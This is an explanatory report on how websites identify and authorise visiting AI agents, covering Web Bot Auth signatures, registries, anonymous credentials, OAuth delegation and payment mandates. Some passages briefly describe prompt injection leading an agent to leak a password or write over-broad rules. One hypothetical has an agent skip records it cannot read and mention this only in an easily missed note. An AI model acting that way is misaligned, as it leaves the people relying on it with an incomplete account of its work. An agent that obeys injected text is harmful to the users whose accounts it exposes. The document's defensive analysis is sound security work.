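Many companies already have bot management as part of a larger product. A web application firewall (WAF) filters requests to a site and blocks common attacks, and vendors have gradually added other defences to it. KuppingerCole, another analyst firm, describes suites that combine a WAF with bot management, protection for the interfaces that programs use, and defence against floods of traffic. Buying these together can be cheaper. Forrester's *Move Over, WAF* cites an architect at a telecommunications company who estimated savings of 70% from replacing separate tools with one platform.

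Forrester agrees that ordinary bot management fits in these suites, but treats agent trust as a separate market for two reasons. The software has to tie an agent to a customer's account and keep that account safe whether the customer or the agent is using it. It also has to serve sales and customer experience, in addition to security. Carielli adds that WAF vendors and content delivery networks, which serve sites' pages from many locations, lack the detailed evidence to judge agents' intent. The Wave therefore excluded them.

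Because of that exclusion, the Wave has no scores to show whether the specialists are better. The boundary between platforms and specialists may not last. Cloudflare, which KuppingerCole lists among the leading WAF vendors, already vets bots that identify themselves, and Forrester says only that platforms do not "typically" include agent trust today. A company that already pays for a platform can test it before buying a second product. It could send an agent to its own site and see whether the platform links the agent to the right customer account, lets it browse but not check out, and withdraws its access when it starts to misbehave.

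## Checking which agent sent a request

An operator that wants sites to recognise its agent has had three main options. It could name the agent in the User-Agent header, publish the IP addresses the agent uses, or share a secret with each site.

The User-Agent header is the easiest way to identify an agent, but anyone can copy it. Even honest operators can't always use it to name their agents. Sites use the header to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, may have to present itself as an ordinary Chromium browser to get pages that work.

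IP addresses are harder to fake. But many operators rent servers from cloud companies, which publish the servers' addresses as their own, and little connects an address to the company renting it. Meunier and Major add that buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the addresses may have a bad reputation from earlier use. A site can also look up the name registered for an address, which is called reverse DNS. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare told a July 2025 meeting that this has operational problems too, according to minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which develops internet standards.

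A shared secret works well between two companies that already do business with each other. An agent that might shop at 10,000 sites would need 10,000 such arrangements. If its operator gave every site the same secret, any of those sites could impersonate the agent at the others, and replacing the secret would mean contacting all of them.

### How Web Bot Auth developed

Public-key signatures avoid this problem because a site needs only the operator's public key, which is safe to publish. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) presented two drafts to the IETF's web protocol group in which bots sign their web requests using an existing standard. At the same time, Cloudflare, where Thibault Meunier works, proposed mutual TLS (mTLS) as an alternative, in which the bot presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection.

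The IETF formed a working group that October. Its charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers crawlers, web archivers and AI agents that visit ordinary websites for their users. It excludes authenticating those users, tracking bots' reputations and detecting bots that don't take part. It also excludes interfaces built for programs, such as one an agent might use to order from a shop without going through its web pages.

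The first drafts met resistance at a November 2025 meeting, where Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem and its use cases first (IETF, 2025). Campbell also suggested that mTLS would use fewer resources. With mTLS, a site can check a certificate once per connection instead of checking every request. But many sites receive their traffic through a network such as Cloudflare, which ends the visitor's encrypted connection and opens another to the site. A signature inside the request can pass through to the site, whereas the certificate check happens only on the first connection.

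The group had planned to send finished specifications for approval in April 2026, but it adopted the signing draft, by Meunier and Sandor Major of Google, only on 1 September. The draft is still a work in progress, so sites and operators that build on it may have to change their software.

### From published key to decision

In the September version, the process has six steps:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file called a key directory. The file normally sits at a fixed path on the operator's domain, so a site can find it without any earlier contact.
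2. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign. It writes them into a short text with the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, and computes a signature from that text.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. `Signature-Agent` gives the address of the keys, `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed and which key it used, and `Signature` contains the signature itself.
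4. If the site does not already have the operator's keys, it fetches them over an encrypted connection and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The site rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.
6. The site applies its own policy to the address, for example by admitting it, limiting its requests or blocking it.

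A site can check requests itself or leave the checking to the network in front of it. Meunier and Major distinguish three possible results of the check. A request is verified if the signature and key are valid, invalid if a check fails, and unverified if the site can't tell, perhaps because the operator's key directory is offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified request as one more signal for bot management, since the operator may have a technical fault.

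### A signed order for the shoes

Suppose the customer's agent has found the shoes for $115 on Thursday and is ready to order. Its operator publishes keys at the made-up address agents.example. The agent sends this request, in which the long codes are shortened and one header is split across several lines:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=4f1c...a9
Content-Type: application/json
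Content-Digest: sha-256=:mN4w...Zk0=:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796292000;expires=1796292060;
    keyid="Qx7d...u2E";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:b8Ty...Pw==:

{"item":"runner-9","quantity":1,"price_usd":115}
```

| Part of the request | What it does |
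|---|---|
| `POST /orders` and `Host` | Ask shop.example to create an order. |
| `Cookie` | Connects the order to the customer's logged-in account. The agent has not signed this part. |
| `Content-Digest` | Gives a short code computed from the order details in the last line. Changing one pair to two would change the code. |
| `Signature-Agent` | Tells the shop where to look for the operator's keys. |
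| `sig1` | Links the three signature headers, which matters if a request has more than one signature. |
| The list in brackets | Names the signed parts: the method (`POST`), the host, the path (`/orders`), the code for the order details and the address of the keys. |
| `created` and `expires` | Make the signature valid for one minute from 10:00 UTC on Thursday 3 December 2026, counted in seconds since 1970. |
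| `keyid` | Identifies which of the operator's published keys to use. |
| `tag` | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature. |
| `Signature` | Contains the code that the shop checks with the public key. |

The agent has signed more than the draft requires. A signature must cover the host (or the full web address of the page) and the address of the keys, and it must include the two times, the key identifier and the tag. The method, path and order details are optional, but they are worth signing here because the request spends money.

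### What the shop learns

If the signature is valid, someone holding a key published at agents.example signed this order. The shop can also tell that the same agent service placed an order last week, even if the service has since moved to different servers.

This does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the order is authorised. The company behind agents.example could be well known, or someone could have registered the domain this morning. The agent's software would sign an order for ten gift cards, or for a pair at $135, in the same way. Checking the customer's permission requires other standards.

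An agent can sign extra headers, including one that states the agent's purpose. The signature would stop anyone from altering the statement on the way to the shop, but would not prove that it is true.

Two companies may both sign one request, for example when an agent service rents a remote browser from another firm. The browser firm's signature can cover the agent's signature, which records that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. According to Meunier and Major, this signature doesn't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. A shop that trusts the agent service but not the browser firm would still have to decide what to do with the order.

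### Why the address is the identity

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by the address where the operator publishes its keys. Operators need to replace their keys from time to time in case someone has copied one, and a site that recognised an agent by its key would treat the agent as new after every replacement. To rotate keys, the operator adds the new one to the directory at that address, leaves the old one there for a while and then removes it. The address stays the same, so the agent keeps any reputation it has built up.

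Whoever controls the address therefore controls the identity. An attacker who takes over the web server at agents.example can publish a new key and sign requests under the operator's name. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at another. The draft includes no protection against this because it is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them.

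Some addresses also identify an agent's operator more clearly than others. The fixed path for key directories is reserved for whoever runs the domain, so keys published there represent the whole domain. The draft also lets operators publish keys at other paths, which might belong to any customer on a domain where many customers have their own pages. Keys at those paths are enough for a site that only wants to limit or log requests from one address. A site needs keys that represent the whole domain if it wants to match an agent to a name in robots.txt, the file in which sites tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

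At the November 2025 meeting, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own address. A fraudster who copies the key from agents.example to copycat.example still lacks the private key, so they can't sign new requests. They can't relabel the operator's old requests either, because the September version requires every signature to cover the address of the keys.

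Meunier and Major describe how a site can credit a request to the wrong agent if it stores keys without recording which address each came from. An attacker could publish its own key at its own address so that the site stores it, then sign a request with that key while giving agents.example as the address. The site would find the key in its store and credit the request to agents.example, whose operator would have no way to notice. Sites must therefore look up the address and key together.

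Letting an unknown agent identify itself also creates a risk, because the site fetches the agent's keys from an address the sender chooses. An attacker could direct the site to a huge file or to a private system inside the site's network. The draft advises sites to limit the size and duration of these fetches and to refuse private addresses.

### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Suppose the agent looks at a shoe on shop.example and signs only the host and the required details. Anyone who obtains a copy of that request, perhaps from a badly protected log, can attach its signature to a different request to the same shop. This is called replay. They could fetch every page or place an order until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a copied one to keep working.

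Signing the method, path and order details limits the signature to one action, but someone could still send the identical order again before the signature expires. To prevent this, the agent can include a nonce, a value meant to be used only once, and the site can reject any nonce it has already seen. The site then has to remember recent nonces across all its servers, and the draft lets the site decide whether to do this.

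The draft makes these protections optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and the overhead adds up for a crawler that fetches millions of them. Signing the contents of a request would require the agent's software to hold all of them in memory before sending. A signature made for one request also uses more bandwidth, because web connections can compress a repeated header but not one that changes each time.

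A shop can require stronger signatures for more important requests. If an agent tries to check out with a weak signature or none, the shop can refuse the request and tell the agent which parts to sign. A shop could reasonably accept host-only signatures on product pages but require checkout signatures to cover the order details and a nonce.

A stolen private key is more serious than a copied signature. The thief can sign any request, and short expiry times do not help because the thief can keep making new signatures. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the operator can only remove the key from its directory. Each site will keep accepting the key until the site's stored copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's sample directory.

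Operators can limit the damage by using a separate key for each agent. This is easier for hosted agents, whose private keys stay on the operator's servers. Agents that run on customers' laptops are the hardest to detect and also the hardest to equip with signatures. If an operator put the same private key in the software on every laptop, any customer could extract it and impersonate the whole service. Giving each laptop its own key would avoid that, but Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. Each laptop could instead send its requests to a server for signing, but this would add delay and show the operator more of what its customers do.

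### Requests without a signature

An unsigned request is not suspicious in itself, even once some agents sign theirs, because most web requests have no signature, including those from people using ordinary browsers. According to Meunier and Major, a site cannot infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. The sender could be a person, a new agent or a thief.

A site that admits signed agents therefore still needs bot management for everyone else. Suppose that in the invented shop with 1,000,000 sessions, 4,000 of the 10,000 sessions by customers' agents carry signatures the shop accepts. The shop can exempt those 4,000 from its detector, but it still has to judge the other 996,000, including 6,000 from customers' agents.

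### Finding out who runs an address

The shop needs another source to learn who is responsible for agents.example. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each operator publish a "signature agent card", a file with the agent's name, contact details, keys and purpose. The card can also state how many requests to expect, whether the agent obeys robots.txt, and whether it is a "fetcher", which acts when a user asks, or a "crawler", which works on its own.

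For the shoe agent, the card might give a support address, mark the agent as a fetcher and list an expected rate of two requests a second. The shop could use the contact details to report a fault, and could investigate if the agent began sending 200 requests a second. But operators write their own cards, and a dishonest operator can describe a scraper as a shopping assistant, so the proposal forbids sites from treating the contents as verified behaviour.

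The same proposal describes registries, which are lists of agents' addresses or cards. Anyone could publish one, even as a file on a code-sharing site, and shops could choose which to use. The proposal sets out the format of the list but not the standard an agent must meet to be listed. A registry that checks company records would be much more useful than one that accepts every submission, and a shop would have to find out which kind it was using.

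The working group also has not adopted the proposal, and several fields still have no agreed format. The proposal's October 2026 version states that the signing protocol does not yet allow the setting that would link a request to a card, but the protocol's September version defines that setting.

Cloudflare already runs its own list. Lee's *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents" in 2025 as a class separate from verified bots, for agents that take direction from end users and sign their requests. ChatGPT Agent and the hosted browser service Browserbase were among the first members. A shop that uses Cloudflare can apply one rule to the whole class instead of researching each address, but it then relies on Cloudflare's judgement about which operators belong there.

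The Agent Name Service, also proposed in 2025, is a directory modelled on the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. Looking up an agent's name would return its address, a description of what it can do and a certificate linking the name to a key. The domain seller GoDaddy has built a version tied to domain names. Such a directory mainly helps people and programs find an agent they want to contact, whereas the shop has to check an agent that has contacted it. A certificate could help the shop confirm the agent's name, but a dishonest operator can register a name too.

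| Source | What it adds to a verified address | What the shop still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Name, contacts, stated purpose and expected traffic | The operator's own description |
| Registry | A list of agents chosen by whoever runs it | That person's or company's standards |
| Cloudflare's signed agents | A ready-made class of agents that sign requests for their users | Cloudflare's vetting |
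| Agent Name Service | A name tied to a key and a description | The checks made at registration |

### Who signs and who verifies

Some large companies already use the draft version of Web Bot Auth. *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the protocol, reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT Agent, and that Google is experimenting with signatures. According to the guide, Cloudflare, Amazon's web application firewall and the hosting company Vercel verify signatures. Cloudflare's hosted browser service also signs its requests.

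Smaller operators can use free code. By November 2025, software for the protocol existed in at least five programming languages, according to slides for the IETF working group. The slides also listed replay among the open questions.

A site's protection may depend on who checks its requests. According to the blog guide, Cloudflare accepts only one signature method, does not check nonces and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. An operator that follows the draft but uses another permitted method would therefore fail Cloudflare's check. Without a nonce check, a copied signature could be reused until it expires.

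These reports cover which companies support the protocol, but not how much agent traffic is signed. Operators may see little reason to sign requests if declaring an agent gets it blocked, as happened in Wang and colleagues' tests. They will have more reason to sign if sites give recognised agents benefits such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher request limit.

### Gatekeeping by large networks

Cloudflare helped write the signing draft, checks signatures for the sites it serves and runs a list of approved agents. Meunier and Major work for Cloudflare and Google, and employees of Cloudflare and Amazon wrote the registry proposal. All three companies also run AI services or sell hosting to companies that do. Critics can reasonably worry that a few networks will decide which agents can use much of the web, and that a small operator will need those networks' approval before any shop will admit its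 agent.

The protocol itself does not require anyone's approval. A student can publish a key on a personal domain, and any site can check it without going through Cloudflare. Publishing a key is cheaper than buying dedicated IP addresses, which should help small operators, among others. Under its charter, the working group is also supposed to avoid bottlenecks and consider effects on the openness of the web.

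That answers only part of the objection. A valid signature from an unknown domain gives a shop little reason to admit the agent, so the shop will look for someone else's opinion. If most shops accept their network's default list, the network becomes a gatekeeper even though the protocol is open. Competing registries would help only if shops use them. An appeals process for operators left off a list would also help, but neither draft provides one.

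### Losing anonymity

Signing also makes it easier to single out a particular bot. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives examples in which the site's interests conflict with the public's. A government site could block a bot that tracks law enforcement activity, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block one that compares prices. Without signatures, these sites can still try to detect such bots, but less precisely.

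Meunier and Major reply that signing is voluntary and that an operator who doesn't want to be identified should not use the protocol. They also say the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But sites set their own policies, and if many of them start to block bot-like visitors that haven't signed, a researcher who wants to stay anonymous will have to either sign or lose access to those sites.

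Rescorla and Barnes propose a way for a bot to show that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. An organisation they call an anchor first vets the bot's operator, for example by checking that it is a registered company, and gives the operator an endorsement. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving something without revealing anything else, to show the shop that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor.

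In return, the shop issues a credential that the bot can use for a limited number of requests. To stop the bot from collecting a new credential whenever it reaches the limit, the proof includes a code that depends on the shop and the current time period. If the bot uses the same endorsement twice in one period, the code will be the same and the shop can refuse to issue another credential. The code is different at each shop, so two shops can't use it to link the bot's visits.

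This lets a shop limit each bot's traffic and admit only bots that meet an anchor's conditions, but the shop cannot block a particular bot by name, audit its actions or build up a reputation for it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some abuse, such as credential stuffing, would be harder to detect. The shop could still use IP addresses and fingerprints, so a bot may not be fully anonymous.

How well the limits work also depends on how hard it is to register. If a credential allows 100 requests a day, a scraper's operator who registers 50 times under different names can make 5,000 requests a day. This would cost the operator $5,000 if each registration cost $100, but if registration is free, the limit does little to restrain the operator. A high fee, however, would also keep out the volunteers and small groups that the proposal is meant to protect.

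Anonymous credentials could create gatekeepers of their own. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors. They compare this to the web's certificate authorities, a fairly small number of organisations whose certificates millions of sites rely on. They expect that a large network could act as its own anchor, but a small site could not, because bots wouldn't bother to register with it. An anchor that refuses an operator could shut it out of many sites at once, although the sites could no longer pick out individual bots.

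The proposal is at an earlier stage than the signing draft and carries a warning that it has not had significant security analysis. The working group is taking it seriously, and the agenda for its July 2026 meeting gave each approach 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). Meunier also co-authored the system that the anonymous version builds on, so the two camps overlap.

A shop could use both. An anonymous credential with a request limit may be enough for an agent that compares shoe prices, since the shop mainly needs to limit traffic. At checkout, the shop would have good reason to require a signature from an address it recognises, because it will learn the customer's name and address anyway and may need to contact the agent's operator if something goes wrong with the order.

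## Checking what the user allowed the agent to do

The easiest way to let an agent order shoes is to give it the password to the customer's account. This works at almost any shop without the shop's cooperation, but it gives the agent all of the customer's rights. An agent that only needs to place one order can also change the delivery address, read years of past purchases and spend from saved cards. The shop sees an ordinary login and keeps no separate record of what the agent did.

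The customer also can't cut off the agent's access without changing the password, which locks out every other device and program that uses it. If a prompt injection gets the agent to reveal the password, a thief can log in without the agent.

A shared login can also hide an agent's limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and offers every record, including a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the other records and adds a standard note that it did not use every record, which the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

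An agent in the customer's own browser can cause most of the same problems without a password, because the customer is already logged in.

### Giving access without the password

With OAuth, the token standard introduced earlier, the shoe agent would get access in six steps:

1. The agent's operator registers its software with the shop and receives an identifier for it.
2. When the customer asks for the shoes, the software sends the customer's browser to the shop's login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
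3. The customer logs in, reads the list and agrees.
4. The shop sends the browser back to the operator with a one-time code.
5. The operator's software exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the shop checks that the token is still valid and covers each one.

The customer should do the third step in a browser the agent doesn't control, because an agent that controls the login page could read the password. If the customer changes their mind, the shop can revoke this agent's token without affecting anything else.

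OAuth is short for "open authorization", but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that it is mainly a system for delegation. An OAuth token records what the customer consented to and how long that consent lasts. The shop still has to decide whether to allow a particular order.

OAuth works only at shops that offer it, and the customer has to log in separately at each one. South and colleagues compare this to setting up a new email program and logging in to every account again. Customers can tolerate this for a few favourite shops, but not when an agent searches hundreds.

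### A token that names the customer and the agent

A token can still leave the shop unsure who is acting. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the customer, so the shop can't tell the two apart. Even if the token has narrow limits, the records don't show which of them acted, just as with a shared password. Under delegation, the token identifies both the customer and the agent acting for them.

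To get a delegation token, the agent's software sends the shop's login service one token representing the customer and another representing the agent. The service checks both and issues a new token that names the two parties separately. The standard makes the agent's token optional and lets the service choose what to issue, so a shop that wants the customer and agent recorded separately has to require this.

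The contents of such a token for the shoe order might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://shop.example/orders",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agents.example" },
  "client_id": "agents-example-shopping",
  "iat": 1796291700,
  "exp": 1796292300,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qx7d...u2E" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "shoe_purchase",
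    "item": "runner-9",
    "max_quantity": 1,
    "max_total_usd": 120,
    "order_before": "2026-12-05T00:00:00Z"
  }]
}
```

| Field | What it tells the shop |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The shop's own login service issued the token. The service also signs it, so nobody can change the contents unnoticed. |
| `aud` | The audience: only the shop's ordering service should accept this token. |
| `sub` | The customer who gave permission. |
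| `act` | The agent acting for that customer. |
| `client_id` | The software that the operator registered with the shop. |
| `iat` and `exp` | The token is valid for ten minutes, from 09:55 to 10:05 UTC on Thursday 3 December 2026. |
| `cnf` | The sender must prove that it holds this key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. |
| `authorization_details` | The limits on the purchase. |

The agent would send this token with its order instead of the customer's login cookie. The token has separate fields for the software and the agent because one registered program may run many agents. Systems currently fill in these fields in different ways, and the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* proposes common rules.

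The ten-minute expiry limits the harm if the customer cancels. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchanged token has no close link to the tokens it came from, so revoking the customer's original token does not necessarily revoke the agent's. The agent can keep getting new short-lived tokens until the customer withdraws permission or Friday ends.

An agent should also avoid asking for too much in one token. Suppose a travel company runs a flight site and a hotel site, and an agent wants to read flight bookings and change hotel bookings. If it requests both permissions for both sites in one token, it is asking to read and change bookings on both. Using a separate token for each site would let it change hotel bookings without being able to change flight bookings.

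### Writing down "one pair, at most $120"

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, adds the details that a permission such as "place orders" leaves out, as in the last field of the sample token. The agent's software sends these details when it asks for permission. The shop can then show the customer a sentence such as "Buy one pair of Runner 9 for up to $120, including delivery, by Friday" and, if the customer agrees, copy the details into the token.

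Ordinary software can compare each incoming order with the token and reject any order that breaks the token's limits, which an identity check could not do.

But the shop has to know what each field means. In this example, `max_total_usd` includes delivery. Another shop might apply the limit to the price before delivery and tax, and charge $128 for a $115 pair. *AI Identity* finds that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software cannot reliably tell whether one permission is narrower than another.

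The shop also has to remember earlier orders, because two orders for one pair each would both fit the token if the shop checked them separately. *Bounded Agents* (2026) argues that OAuth and these extensions authorize an agent to act for a user when the service issues the token, but do not account for what the agent has done since. They also do not restrict combinations of permitted actions. For example, permission to read the customer's address and permission to post product reviews may each be harmless, but together they let an agent publish the address.

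*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, handles repeated orders by reserving part of the limit before each purchase. If two copies of the shoe agent try to order at the same time, one reserves the single pair and receives a credential that works once. The other cannot order because nothing is left to reserve.

### Passing permission along a chain

The shopping agent may hand part of its task to another agent, such as one that specialises in checkouts. The second agent needs to place the order but not to read the customer's past purchases. Its permission should therefore be narrower than the first agent's, and never wider.

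Token exchange can record this chain by listing the checkout agent as the current actor, with the shopping agent nested inside the same field. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain does not narrow anyone's permissions, which could stay the same at every step. The record may also be unreliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. The draft offers six formats, some of which reveal only part of the chain.

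Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* similarly finds that existing tools handle one handover better than several, and that a service at the end of a long chain may not be able to identify who the request is for.

Some systems use cryptography to enforce the narrowing. Zhou and Zhang describe one that uses Macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen. The shopping agent could add "place orders only" before passing its token on, and the checkout agent could not remove that restriction. Another system in their survey handles revocation when several people share an agent. If two parents have each authorised the same shopping agent and one withdraws permission, the agent keeps only the access that the other parent has allowed.

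Transaction tokens carry permission through the programs inside one company. Suppose the shop has separate programs for checkout, stock and delivery. When the agent's order arrives, the shop exchanges the access token for a signed transaction token, which fixes the customer's identity and the order details. Each program checks this token before doing its part. If an attacker takes over the stock program and changes the order from one pair to ten, the delivery program can detect that the order no longer matches the token.

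Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, expect these tokens to last for minutes at most. The tokens work only within a group of systems that share security rules, so the shop could not send one to an outside courier. The IETF working group had agreed on the draft by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes replacing the token at each handover between agents while keeping the original customer and agent fixed. That proposal is an individual's draft, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November.

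The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an agent get access to another company's service through an identity provider, where employees log in once to reach all their work software. Suppose an employee's agent needs delivery records from a courier. The agent's software shows the identity provider that the employee has logged in and asks for access to the courier. If company policy allows it, the provider issues a signed statement, which the courier accepts in exchange for an access token. The employee doesn't have to log in to the courier separately.

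This works only if the courier already trusts the company's identity provider for employee logins (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, 2026). It therefore suits businesses with an existing relationship better than a customer's agent visiting a new shop. The May 2026 version of that specification was still a working group draft. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026), which covers the more general problem of carrying identity and permission between organisations, was also a working group draft.

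### A permission the user signs

In the systems above, a company's server issues the token after the user agrees. South and colleagues propose that the user should also sign the permission. (Tobin South, the lead author, also wrote the OpenID Foundation white paper discussed earlier.) Their framework extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three tokens:

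- A user ID token identifies the customer, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits, for example that it cannot watch video.
- A delegation token, signed by the customer, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

The customer logs in to an identity provider and registers the agent there, although the agent's operator could do this in the background. The customer then issues the delegation token. A shop that receives it checks the customer's signature, confirms with the provider that both ID tokens are genuine, and reads the limits before allowing anything. The token can include an address where the shop can check whether the customer has revoked it.

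Most customers will not write an agent's limits in a form that a shop's software can read. South and colleagues therefore suggest that customers write the limits in plain language and have an AI model turn them into formal rules, which the customers check before signing. In their example, a user lets an agent work on files for one project but keeps it out of financial folders. The model lists the folders that fit each description, and the user corrects the list.

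Ordinary software enforces the finished rules, so if a prompt injection later tells the agent to open a financial folder, the file system will block the attempt. South and colleagues find that such rules work best for things a system can list, such as folders, databases and web addresses. They are less suitable for open-ended tasks, where an instruction like "write a fair summary" is hard to enforce.

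The translation is the weak point because the model may misread the instruction, or a prompt injection may make it write rules that allow too much. The customer should catch some of these errors when reviewing the rules, but South and colleagues expect people to miss subtle ones, especially in long lists. They left testing the translation for later work, so the framework has no measured error rate.

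### Payment mandates and card networks

A customer could put their card number in the agent's instructions and tell it not to spend more than $120. South and colleagues advise against this because the limit then depends on the model following instructions. They prefer that the booking service or shop store the card and enforce the limit. Payment companies have developed schemes that also let shops and banks check an agent's purchase.

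Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, identifies the agent to the shop. The agent signs its requests using the standard that underlies Web Bot Auth, and the shop checks the signature against keys that Visa lists for approved agents. *Agentic Commerce*, a test site under Cloudflare's name, describes the protocol as the current standard for this purpose, with others expected to follow.

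Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, controls the use of the card by replacing its number with a token tied to a particular agent and to limits the customer has accepted. The agent presents the token at checkout, and the card network and the customer's bank check it before approving the payment. Mastercard planned to make the scheme available to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season. A card limit stops the agent from overspending, but not from buying the wrong $115 pair.

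Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records the customer's agreement to a purchase in mandates, which are signed statements of what the customer has authorised. If the customer is present, the shop signs the basket to confirm the goods and the price, and the customer then signs it on their own device. If the customer will be away, they can sign limits in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase within those limits.

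*Provable Authority* describes two mechanisms that protect a mandate. The mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details, so nobody can attach it to a different basket. It also names a key, and anyone using the mandate must prove they hold that key. The protocol returns a receipt afterwards. The paper also describes work by Lan and colleagues that makes mandates single-use and ties them more closely to their context, because a valid mandate could otherwise be replayed when several requests arrive at once.

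| Scheme | Who signs or issues what | What the others check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its requests | The shop checks that Visa has approved the agent | Whether the customer wanted this purchase |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard issues a card token for one agent | The card network and bank check the agent and the limits | Whether the goods are the right ones |
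| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The shop signs the basket, and the customer signs the basket or advance limits | The shop and payment companies check that the purchase matches the mandate | Whether the customer understood what they signed |

These schemes can work together because they check different things. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol covers another part of the process, the messages exchanged when an agent checks out. Payment companies and AI developers lead all of these schemes, and none is a finished IETF standard, so a shop may have to support several.

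A customer can also limit how much money the agent has available to spend. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare offers a wallet that customers fill by bank transfer and let their agents spend from. The money becomes stablecoins, digital currency pegged to the dollar. The wallet's spending controls are optional, but even without them, a customer who puts in only $120 cannot lose more than that.

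### Cloudflare's case for recognising the user

Akamai's example of a scalper using a trusted agent service showed why a site may need to tell that service's users apart. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) argues that sites need a safe way to identify and manage traffic from such services. It mainly covers hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats local agents separately.

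*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 14 problems in Cloudflare's paper, including disputed orders, abused passwords and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the adverts. Cloudflare's main rule, the "Intermediation Principle", is that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A shop should therefore be able to recognise, serve and hold responsible a customer who sends an agent, just as if the customer had come in person. It should also be able to hold the agent and its operator responsible, because agents can work around the clock and do many things at once.

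Cloudflare argues that sites used to have another option: they could block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to switch them off. It says this will stop working when agents make up most traffic, which it thinks may happen soon. This part of the argument is a forecast, since the paper gives no figure for agents' current share and Packer's count was very low.

The principle that an agent should not change the relationship between user and site is sensible for purchases, but it also limits what sites can ask for. A person can read a news site or compare shoe prices without giving a name. Under this principle, a person who sends an agent to compare prices should be able to stay anonymous too.

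The paper proposes a four-level scale of user identity, which would let sites ask for different amounts of information for different purposes. For example, a shop could let an agent read product pages without knowing anything about its user, require a stable account before the agent reserves a limited-edition shoe, and ask for a name and address only when the agent places an order.

It also announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which plans to take this work to the IETF and other standards bodies. Cloudflare had not named the members when Rijo wrote about the coalition, so it is hard to judge whether it represents agent operators and users as well as sites, which are Cloudflare's customers.

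Sites can already use a Cloudflare tool to act against a single user of a shared agent. When someone logs in, Cloudflare converts the username into a Hashed User ID, a code that stays the same for that account on that site. In the earlier example of a scalper using a popular agent, a shop could block the scalper's code and keep serving everyone else.

Cloudflare's documentation, *Account Abuse Protection*, says that sites have to switch the feature on and lists it as early access for large bot management customers. The code identifies an account, so it doesn't cover an agent that browses without logging in, and a scalper with 20 accounts has 20 codes. It keeps a site from blocking too many people, but when a customer and their agent share a password, it doesn't show which of them is using the account or what the customer allowed.

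### Holding users responsible without tracking them

Giving each person one permanent identifier would be the simplest way to hold an agent's user responsible, but shops could then combine their records to see everything that person's agents had bought or looked at. Hashed User IDs avoid this because the same username produces a different code on each site. Cloudflare still handles the login that produces the code, so customers have to trust it with that information.

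An identity provider could learn even more. South and colleagues warn that if a company such as Google or Facebook confirmed every agent's identity, it could track each agent's user across services. Giving each service a different pseudonym would stop the services from comparing records, but the provider could still track the user.

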